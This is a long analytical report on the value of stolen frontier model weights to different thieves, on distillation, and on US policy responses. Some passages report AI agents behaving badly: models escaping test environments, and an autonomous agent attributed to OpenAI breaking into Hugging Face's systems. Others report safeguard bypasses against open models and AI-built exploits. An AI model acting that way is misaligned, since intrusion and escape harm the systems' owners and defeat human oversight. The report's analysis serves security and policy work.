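A thief who sold access to a stolen model would struggle to match the developer's prices. Running a model is much cheaper per user when many people share the chips, and a thief would start without the millions of customers who can keep a developer's chips busy. vLLM's best speed for a single user was 370 tokens a second from 16 chips, or 23 per chip. LMSYS reports 2,633 tokens a second per chip when a cluster handles many requests together. At Spheron's price of $6.74 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost about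 $81 at the first speed and 71 cents at the second. The two groups used different software and may count tokens differently, so the ratio is rough.

The thief's best chance would be with a model the developer hasn't released, because nobody else would be selling it. The developer could end that advantage by releasing the model too, though Banerjee wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow the release. A developer withholding the model for safety reasons might hesitate longer.

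The developer can also recognise its own model by a secret passphrase or a watermark hidden in the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that such watermarks took few resources to add and were reasonably robust. A watermark won't stop a buyer from running the model in private, but it would let the developer prove the theft if a copy surfaced.

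A buyer's stolen model would also soon be outdated. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 by the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November, so anyone who bought a stolen copy of Fable 5 on its release day would have been a version behind within three months.

Stolen weights also have few buyers. Banerjee assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would want them, and notes that a thief may get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after the first theft. A state that stole a model would probably rather use it than sell it to a competitor.

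### How much AI speeds up AI research

Most uses of a stolen model become less valuable to the thief as free models improve, but a thief who uses the model for AI research keeps the resulting methods and models. The size of this lasting gain depends on how much current models speed up research, and the best evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

METR, an evaluation organisation, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

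Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. If 80% is right, AI assistance alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and only 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%. The case for a steady acceleration rests on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hasn't changed since 2025,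 apart from one jump at Mythos.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods, so if AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

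Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits. Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, inferred from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. That implies that six people with agents are worth at least ten without them, a gain of 1.7 times or more. This is a minimum based on a hypothetical question, but it is far below tenfold.

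A thief's gain also depends on what kind of help the model can give. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgment and, when they sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, credited those ideas to people. By GPT-6.2 Astra, they said, OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for pretraining. A thief who stole the older model would have gained mostly programming help, available around the clock.

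### One copy or a national effort

Speeding up a large research organisation takes far more than one copy of the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A September report from OpenAI with the same main title gave a median of just over $600 a day for mid-August, so the value of the median researcher's use roughly quadrupled in two months.

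At $2,400 a day each, 1,000 researchers would use $876 million a year. This figure is rough because OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models. The total would also fall to $600 million if researchers worked 250 days a year, and it could be higher if a few heavy users raise the average above the median.

A thief would pay for chips instead of tokens. One way to estimate how many chips it would need for the same work is to see how many the same money would rent. At Spheron's prices, $2.4 million a day would rent about 1,850 groups of eight B300s, or nearly 15,000 chips. This is probably too many, because list prices for tokens include the developer's profit. Another way is to count tokens. At an illustrative $15 per million, each researcher's $2,400 a day buys 160 million tokens. Eight chips running at LMSYS's best speed could produce that much for about 11 researchers, so 1,000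 researchers would need about 700 chips. This is probably too few, because the thief's software is unlikely to be as good, and because $2,400 probably buys more than 160 million tokens, since agents reread a lot of text that costs less than $15 per million.

One copy of a K3-sized model is therefore enough for a small team, such as a hacking unit or a dozen researchers. Matching OpenAI's level of use for 1,000 researchers would take between several hundred and many thousands of chips, and several times as many for a model with 10 trillion weights. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, so a large company or a state could probably supply that many chips, but it could not use them for experiments and training at the same time.

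### Months that the thief keeps

Suppose a thief's research runs 1.3 times as fast with the stolen model as with the best alternative for six months. The thief makes 6 × 1.3 = 7.8 months of progress and ends up 1.8 months ahead of where it would have been. Free models then overtake the stolen one and the research returns to its old pace, but the thief keeps the 1.8-month gain because each later model starts from a better base.

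At 14 ECI points a year, a 1.8-month lead equals 2.1 points. The lead builds up over the first half-year and then holds, so it adds up to about 1.6 point-years by the end of the year. That is twice the 0.78 point-years from only using a stolen public model when the alternative trails by four months, and the total grows by 2.1 point-years for each further year the lead lasts.

A thief whose research runs m times as fast for T months saves (m − 1) × T months. The result varies widely with the assumptions.

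| Research speed with the stolen model | Duration | Months saved | ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 6 months | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1.3 times at first, falling evenly to no advantage | 6 months | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1.3 times | 6 months | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1.3 times | 12 months | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 1.7 times (AI's effect at Anthropic, if METR is right) | 6 months | 4.2 | 4.9 |

The second row is more realistic than the third for most thieves, because the alternative keeps improving during the six months and narrows the advantage.

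The gain can also compound. A developer that is 1.8 months further along has better models of its own to help with the next round of research. If these models made the next six months of research 1.05 times as fast, the developer would save another 0.3 months. Cotra thinks this kind of feedback could be extremely fast at Anthropic, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, which probably slows a follower less than a leader because the leader has already shown which ideas work.

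Almost every input here is a guess, including the six months. Nobody has measured how much a stolen model would speed up anyone's research, so 1.3 is an illustration. METR's figure compares Anthropic's recent pace with its earlier one, but a thief would gain only the speedup beyond what another good model would have provided.

The assumption that the thief keeps the saved time is probably the weakest. It holds for a developer that advances through its own research. But a developer that relies on distilling other companies' models can't surpass those models through distillation, so faster research would save it less time.

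### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes a theft of this kind. In early 2027 an American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the speed at which the company finds better algorithms. OpenBrain uses the model only internally. Chinese agents steal the weights, and China's leading AI company, DeepCent, starts using Agent-2 to speed up its own research. The American government retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent.

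The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such a theft would work. But its premise has held up better than many readers expected. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

Tripling the rate of algorithmic progress would make overall progress only about 1.8 times as fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithms, so algorithms contribute about 41% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If DeepCent got the same benefit as OpenBrain, it would make nearly five extra months of progress in half a year.

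A common argument is that a stolen model wouldn't help a follower's AI research, because the follower lacks chips more than it lacks a good model. Epoch AI considers compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and expects richer companies to pull further ahead by running more copies of the best models on their own research. In April 2026 it thought this effect was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

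Cotra's simple model shows how much the chip shortage could matter. Suppose the leader's agents do the work of eight extra researchers for every human one, which makes labour nine times as productive and discovery three times as fast. A follower with the same number of people steals the model but has the chips for only a tenth as many agents. Those agents do the work of 0.8 extra researchers per person, so discovery runs √1.8, or about 1.34, times as fast. Overall progress is then only 1.14 times as fast, and six months at that pace saves about 0.8 months, a sixth of what the leader would have saved. The time saved by the theft itself would be even less, because the follower could have run a free model on the same chips.

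This reply is strong for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the gap Epoch AI describes for some Chinese developers. It is weaker for a state that gathers its chips in one place, as China does in *AI 2027*. It also assumes that the stolen model doesn't make the chips more productive. A good model can write faster low-level code for them, so each experiment takes less time. But scaling01 found that Kimi K3 already matched Claude Fable 5 on a benchmark of this skill in July 2026, so a follower could have had that help without stealing a model.

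## How the gain differs from one thief to another

The same stolen weights could put one thief half a year ahead and barely help another, depending mostly on which model each would otherwise use and how many chips each has.

### An AI company near the frontier

Of all possible thieves, a company such as Moonshot or Alibaba has the best alternative to stealing, because it already owns a good model and can distil American ones. If its best model trails the public frontier by two to four months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro does, stealing a released model would save it at most that much time.

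Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argue that outsiders overestimate Chinese developers. They may be right, but this matters less for theft than it seems to, because a company that can keep distilling can use the distilled model instead of stolen weights, however little of that model is its own work.

Theft is also riskier than distillation. Wildeford and Bearman think Chinese companies went ahead with distillation because they expected almost no consequences. The two writers want the United States to impose sanctions under a law against stealing trade secrets, but concede that applying it to distillation would be a novel interpretation. Copying secret files from a private server would fit that law much more easily. A company that stole the weights of a released model would therefore be taking a bigger legal risk to gain a few months at most.

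An unreleased model is a better target. Stealing one with an internal lead of one to two months, like Model 2 or Mythos Preview, would put the company three to six months ahead. The company could also use the model for research. If its research ran 1.3 times as fast at first and that advantage fell steadily to zero over those three to six months, it would permanently save between half a month and a month.

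A rival can sometimes distil even a restricted model instead of stealing its weights. AllSides' *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on a group that used Mythos Preview without permission. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group relied on information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company, to guess where the model was hosted. The group used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. A rival with such access could have distilled the model, at least until Anthropic shut the access off.

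### A military or intelligence hacking unit

A hacking unit needs few copies of the model. Even one copy, running on eight rented chips and working on one target at a time for 48 hours each, would get through about 180 targets a year.

The unit's alternative is a model it can run privately or one from a domestic company. Wildeford and Bearman cite research that found Chinese military and police bodies were already using DeepSeek's models. A unit in China might also get a domestic model before the public does. Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it gave selected security partners controlled access.

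Such a unit gains most where open models fail outright, as Kimi K3 did at arbitrary code execution in July 2026. A unit that had stolen a leading closed model by then would have had an ability that no downloadable model had, but probably only until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, which it planned to do in late August.

Software with secret source code may be an exception. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 security fixes for the Windows kernel, without the source code, and the model built eight full attacks. Epoch AI's researchers haven't run the same test on open-weight models, so nobody can say yet how far behind those models are on this kind of target.

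Large intelligence services already employ people who can do this work, so they have less reason to steal a model. But Anthropic says a shortage of experts had limited the analysis of such fixes more than any other step. A stolen model would therefore let a large service build more attacks sooner, and might let a smaller one build attacks it otherwise couldn't. The gain would also outlast the model's lead, because the service would keep the documents it copied during those months.

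### A state with no AI industry

Russia is the best-documented example of a state that depends on other countries' models. According to Wildeford and Bearman, sanctions have prevented it from developing frontier models on its own, and its military developers are adapting Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen and DeepSeek, for use in Ukraine. The developers run the models on isolated networks to process intelligence and analyse reconnaissance.

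A thief in this position gains the full lead that closed models have over open-weight ones, which has mostly been three to six months on general tests. It could stay ahead for longer if it stole the weights just after a big release such as Claude Fable 5.2. But it would probably lose a month or two getting the model to run, because it has fewer engineers with the right experience. It would also have little left once open-weight models catch up, since it can't use the stolen model to build better ones.

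The known military uses don't obviously need the best model. Open-weight models already sort intercepted messages and summarise reports fairly well, so the practical gain from stealing a better model is probably smaller than the gap in benchmark scores.

A state would have a stronger case for theft if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, because the free models it could use instead would stop improving. A stolen model that started 8 ECI points ahead would still be 8 points ahead a year later. That is a gain of 8 point-years in that year alone, compared with 2.3 in total if free models kept improving at the usual pace. Z.ai's two-week delay is a very small step in that direction, but it shows that a Chinese developer will hold back weights when it thinks a model is dangerous. A state that worried about losing access to new free models might steal one as insurance.

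### A criminal group

Criminals can already do a lot with free models. In Epoch AI's October test, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and Barry, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, 2026). It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest attack took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked the work.

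The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, and a gang would have to pay for some of that, though probably not all. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that the Chrome failure is weak evidence of safety, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro a few days later.

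These results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Mythos Preview at this work, because the two tests differed. Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test, which counted each fix separately. GLM-5.3 scored six out of six in Epoch AI's test, which counted whole releases and let the model pick the most promising fix in each. Anthropic's test also aimed for attacks that let the attacker run code, while Epoch AI's aimed for attacks that read a file from the victim's computer.

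Safeguards haven't stopped criminals from using free models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that people on Russian-language hacking forums were discussing how easily they could bypass GLM-5.2's restrictions. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's restrictions 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques.

Criminals who want to use a frontier model can also hijack a company's paid access to it, which is easier than stealing the weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, calls this "LLMjacking" and reports that hackers often resell the access. Google's investigators saw some victims incur more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, roughly what Epoch AI spent on its whole Firefox experiment. The hijacker gets frontier ability at the victim's expense, but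 the developer's filters still apply.

Attacks on Chrome may be among the few jobs for which a gang would need stolen weights, and most gangs can make money without them. A gang that obtained a leading model's weights might gain more by demanding a ransom from the developer than by using them. If the developer refused to pay, the gang might publish the weights.

### Someone who publishes the weights

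If someone posted the weights online, a hacking unit, a gang and a rival company could each download them that day, and each would gain whatever it would have gained by stealing them.

The harm to defenders depends on what UK AISI calls preparation time, the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same hacking ability becomes available without safeguards. UK AISI's measured lag of four to seven months is an estimate of its length. Anthropic tried to use this period by giving Mythos Preview to selected defenders first. Those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

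A public leak would end defenders' preparation time on the day it happened. If somebody had posted Mythos Preview's weights in early May, a month after Anthropic announced the model, defenders would have had one month to prepare instead of the nearly five between the announcement and the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Without the leak, a flaw that they found on the day of the announcement and needed three months to fix would have been patched everywhere by early July, well before that release. With the leak, it would have been open to every attacker for two months.

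A leak also gives the model to the defenders whom Anthropic left out, and Fasano and colleagues accept that freely available hacking ability helps defenders too. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open models favour overall, but their Firefox result is a reason to expect attackers to benefit first. The model attacked flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, because the fixes hadn't yet reached users. In the personal blog post *a year to fix security*, jyn likewise calls deploying the fixes the hard part that remains. More copies of a good model would do much more to help people find flaws than to speed up the installation of updates.

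A theft that stays private also reduces the time defenders have to prepare, but only against one attacker. The defenders may not know about it, in which case they have no reason to hurry.

### What followed the earlier leaks

Both of the past leaks that RAND counted made the weights public. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, without much effect.

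Within another week, a programmer had released software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Stanford researchers then trained the smallest version on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The leak let people whom Meta had never approved do the same, so in this case the leaked weights were useful for distillation rather than a replacement for it. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

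The leaked LLaMA files have not led to any well-known case of serious harm. This is mild reassurance at best, because LLaMA could do very little that would have helped an attacker, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a compressed Mistral model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Mistral's chief executive called it an old model and confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The company did little to fight the leak and released a stronger model the next month.

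Both leaks came from people outside the developer who had authorized access to the weights, and neither seems to have involved a break-in. Leading developers now rarely share the weights of their best models, so these cases are a poor guide to how often hackers or spies will succeed.

### The public record of thefts

No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights as of early December 2026. The nearest case this year involved Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a breach in early October affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. Fireworks linked the breach to a cybercriminal group. The models belonged to customers, and there is no sign that any was a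 leading developer's frontier model.

Other incidents exposed source code or gave access to models without exposing weights. Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed more than 500,000 lines of source code for about three hours. It also describes a fault that briefly let some OpenAI customers select unreleased models from a menu.

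The lack of a confirmed theft is strong evidence that no thief has published a leading model's weights, because publication could not stay secret for long. It is much weaker evidence that no state has stolen them. If you thought there was a 20% chance that a state had stolen a frontier model, and an 80% chance that such a theft would stay secret, hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to about 17%.

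Secrecy on that scale is plausible. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that no rule requires AI developers to publicly disclose when their models escape test environments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so at the time of its report, and KQED cautioned that the other developers' silence didn't prove they had nothing to disclose.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. A theft of weights, by contrast, might have no outside victim to report it, and the developer might not notice it.

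### Comparing the five thieves

The table gives the number of months each thief would stay ahead of its best alternative, before subtracting the time needed to get the model running. It uses a lag of two to four months for the AI company, three to six for the state without an AI industry, and four to seven for the hacking unit and the gang, for whom hacking ability matters most. The figures for an unreleased model are one to two months higher. All the figures are rough, and a release that advanced the frontier sharply would raise them.

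| Thief | Best alternative | Chips it would use | Lead from a released model | Lead from an unreleased model | What it keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company near the frontier | its own model, improved by distillation | hundreds to thousands, for research | 2–4 months | 3–6 months | up to about a month of research progress |
| Hacking unit | open-weight or domestic model | 8 to 16 per copy, few copies | 4–7 months | 5–9 months | stolen documents and access to networks |
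| State with no AI industry | open-weight model, often Chinese | 8 to 16 per copy, perhaps smuggled | 3–6 months | 4–8 months | very little |
| Criminal group | open-weight model or hijacked accounts | 8 to 16, rented or hijacked | none for most crimes, 4–7 months for the hardest | none for most crimes, 5–9 months for the hardest | money |
| Publisher | not relevant | none | none for itself, but every other thief gets its own lead | the same, with longer leads | nothing, but the public keeps the model |

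## Whether guarding weights helps while outputs leak

However much a developer spends on guarding its weights, anyone who opens an account can still buy the model's answers. If a rival can train on those answers and stay about four months behind, guarding the weights of a model already on sale is largely pointless, because a thief usually gains only a few months by stealing them. But that gain depends on how good a model the thief could have made from the answers, so blocking distillation makes the weights more valuable.

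### Four cases

Suppose a rival trails the frontier by four months while it can distil American models, and would trail by eight if American companies blocked distillation completely. The eight months is an assumption, since nobody has measured the effect. By the ½gL² formula, doubling the lag would quadruple the total gain from stealing a released model, from 0.78 to 3.1 point-years at 14 ECI points a year.

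The table shows how far behind the frontier the rival would be, on average, over one year. In the second row, the rival steals the best model on sale on the first day and never improves its copy.

| | Outputs leak (4-month lag) | Outputs protected (8-month lag, assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights guarded | 4.7 points behind | 9.3 points behind |
| Weights stolen once | 3.9 points behind | 6.2 points behind |

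While outputs leak, guarding the weights keeps the rival only 0.8 points further behind, which is less than the margin of error in a typical ECI score. Once outputs are protected, guarding the weights keeps the rival 3.1 points further behind. If a developer with neither defence expected one theft a year and had only released models to lose, it would gain more by protecting its outputs first (2.3 points) than by guarding its weights first (0.8 points).

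That changes if the rival can break in whenever it likes. A rival that stole the newest model every three months would trail by less than two points on average, however well the companies protected their outputs, because it would never need to distil anything. Protecting outputs also makes a break-in four times as rewarding in this example, so companies that protect their outputs well should expect more attempts to steal their weights.

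Thieves who never distil, such as a criminal gang or a state with no AI industry, are also affected. Chinese developers make most of the strongest free models, so if those developers slow down, these thieves will have worse alternatives to stealing.

The objection doesn't apply to unreleased models, since outsiders can't query them. By the same formula, stealing a model three months before its release is worth 2.4 point-years if the alternative trails by four months and 5.9 if it trails by eight.

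### How much the lag might lengthen

The best evidence so far comes from November 2026, when Z.ai missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, until new American rules on overseas computing threatened to push it into 2027. If the safeguards delayed Z.ai by a month, lengthening a four-month lag to five, the gain from stealing a released model would rise from 0.78 to 1.2 point-years, well short of quadrupling. A single delay with several causes is weak evidence, and Z.ai released a smaller model in the meantime that it says performs like others up to four times its size.

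Rivals can also switch to distilling a different company's model. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this after OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy. If the best model a rival can still distil is two months behind the frontier, and the rival trails that model by four months, it will trail the frontier by six. If blocking distillation everywhere would have increased the lag from four months to eight, a single company with weak defences could undo about half of that increase. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can freely distil from that developer's model.

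### What to protect first

CNAS regards distillation as a strategic threat in its own right. American companies have invested in protecting their weights from hackers and insiders, but distillers bypass those protections because they don't need the weights. Distillation also lets a company short of chips produce its training data on American hardware, leaving its own chips free for other work. CNAS also worries that if AI is about to speed up AI research, a follower that has distilled its way close to the frontier will start that period in a better position. These are reasons to protect outputs as well as weights. CNAS also wants to keep chip controls, because a developer still needs computing power to train a model on the answers it collects.

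In a commentary published by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Sokhansanj agrees that mass distillation deserves a response but argues that comparing it to theft leads to the wrong rules. Sokhansanj would target false identities, proxy networks and other ways of evading a ban, but would not restrict training on outputs.

American computer-fraud law fits that approach fairly well. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it as covering people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, so a customer who only breaks the terms of service is generally not liable under it. A company that returns under false names after a provider has closed its accounts is more likely to be liable. Sokhansanj mainly fears that lawmakers will go further and create something like a property right in model outputs. Such a right would let the leading companies, which trained on other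 people's work, stop others from learning from theirs.

The two also disagree about how much evidence the government needs. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to find out how much distillation contributes, and whether free models already provide the same dangerous abilities, before the government adopts stronger measures. CNAS thinks policymakers can't wait for complete information. Knowing how much distillation contributes would show which column of the table is closer to reality. If it contributes little, blocking it would hardly lengthen the lag, and stealing a released model's weights would gain a thief almost as little as it does now.

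A third approach is to concentrate protection on models that outsiders can't query. *Lock Down the Labs*, the 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, leaned this way by emphasizing models that can automate AI research. This is probably the best use of a limited security budget, but developers can't always separate these models from the ones they offer to the public. If Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 do share their weights, the weights on the servers that answer ordinary customers need as much protection as those of an unreleased model.

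### American policy so far

The White House backed the accusations by Anthropic and other companies in a memorandum, NSTM-4, dated 23 April 2026. CNAS says the memorandum previews steps to help American companies defend themselves, including by sharing government information with them, and to hold the foreign distillers accountable. According to Sokhansanj, Michael Kratsios, who issued the memorandum, also recognised legitimate distillation as a vital part of making open models.

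Little had followed from the executive branch by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no comprehensive federal policy on distillation. The Commerce Department had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, its export blacklist, for distilling. It had added Z.ai in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military, according to Just Security.

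The main bill in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its stated purpose is to prevent foreign adversaries from extracting key features of closed-source American models. Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. CNAS says the State Department would regularly assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and an interagency committee would have to decide whether to add them to the Entity List.

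The president could also freeze their property in the United States. Legisletter's *H.R. 8283* (2026) says the first names could be public within 210 days of enactment. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $35 million in spending through 2031.

The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

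The Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) describes critics' concerns that the bill's definitions rely too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can rewrite at any time. The public list might also rest on AI companies' own accusations. The report relays suggestions to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. The first is close to what Sokhansanj recommends, and both seem reasonable given how many errors the September advisory contained about which models DeepSeek could have used.

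A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and then write voluntary standards for preventing them. Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, said that rivals may be choosing to stay six to 12 months behind at 5 to 10% of the cost, and could overtake American companies if the market falters (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). On 20 November, the Select Committee on the CCP and investigators from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for more sharing of threat information and for penalties on illicit extraction. NSTM-4 had outlined much the same steps seven months earlier.

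Just Security argues that companies will keep distilling until they face consequences for it. It proposes first adding them to the Entity List, then imposing limited sanctions, and freezing their assets only if they don't stop. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment than as a way to stop distillation.

Heavy sanctions for distillation might also make weight theft more likely. Theft is now much riskier than distillation, which gives a company like Moonshot a good reason to stick to distilling. If the company already faced full sanctions for distilling, it would have less to lose by stealing weights, and the weights would be worth more to it if it had also lost access to the outputs of American models. Keeping the harshest sanctions in reserve, as Just Security proposes, would reduce this problem.

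### How well the defences work and what they cost

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious prompts and accounts, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers and comparing evidence with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access.

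The last of these is difficult. A distiller can split its requests between OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon so that each sees only part of the campaign. CNAS says uncertainty about antitrust and communications-privacy law slows companies that want to pool what they know. Amazon also promises its cloud customers that it won't share their prompts and answers with the companies that made the models.

Detection and tighter access have had the clearest results. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a fall of about 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect from Claude. A new defence covers the blocks of reasoning that a program sends back, along with the earlier messages, when it continues a conversation with Claude. Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking* explains that from Claude Fable 5.1 onwards, the API checks that nothing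 before a block has changed and that the model receiving it may read it. This presumably stops distillers from giving a new model's reasoning to an older, less guarded model and asking it to write the reasoning out.

A cut of that size would still leave a useful amount of data. The campaigns Anthropic had disclosed by June probably totaled 450 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. A 90% cut would have left at least 45 billion, and a 99% cut 4.5 to 11 billion, compared with the 4 billion that trained the R1 students. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes a fall in reasoning tokens, so distillers may have lost fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic also can't count extraction it fails to detect.

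Altering answers looks less promising. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues studied antidistillation sampling in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026). This method shifts the teacher's choice of words towards those that would make a student worse. On school mathematics problems, it lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% but also lowered the teacher's by 20%. The altered answers often contained repetitive passages, and deleting these before training raised the student's accuracy significantly. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence tested only against naive attackers can give companies and regulators false confidence. Real distillers are not naive, since Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures, according to the September advisory.

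Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum points out that every common method of adversarial distillation also has benign uses, so providers will sometimes mistake one for the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false-positive rate below 0.1% for Anthropic's classifiers, but says customers may have to pay for a wrongly blocked request even when they get no answer. If Claude handled a hypothetical billion honest requests a day, a 0.1% false-positive rate would block a million of them. Alibaba's campaign averaged 640,000 requests a day, so most of the blocked requests could come from honest customers even if the classifiers caught every one of Alibaba's.

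The checks on reasoning also create work for programmers. Software that shortens or rewrites a long conversation to save money changes the text before a reasoning block, so the API either rejects the request or drops the block. Anthropic enforces the checks by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026, so most existing customers are unaffected for now.

Altered answers could harm a wrongly suspected customer more than a blocked request would. A programmer who gets an error message knows to try again or use another model, but one who gets a subtly worse answer may rely on it.
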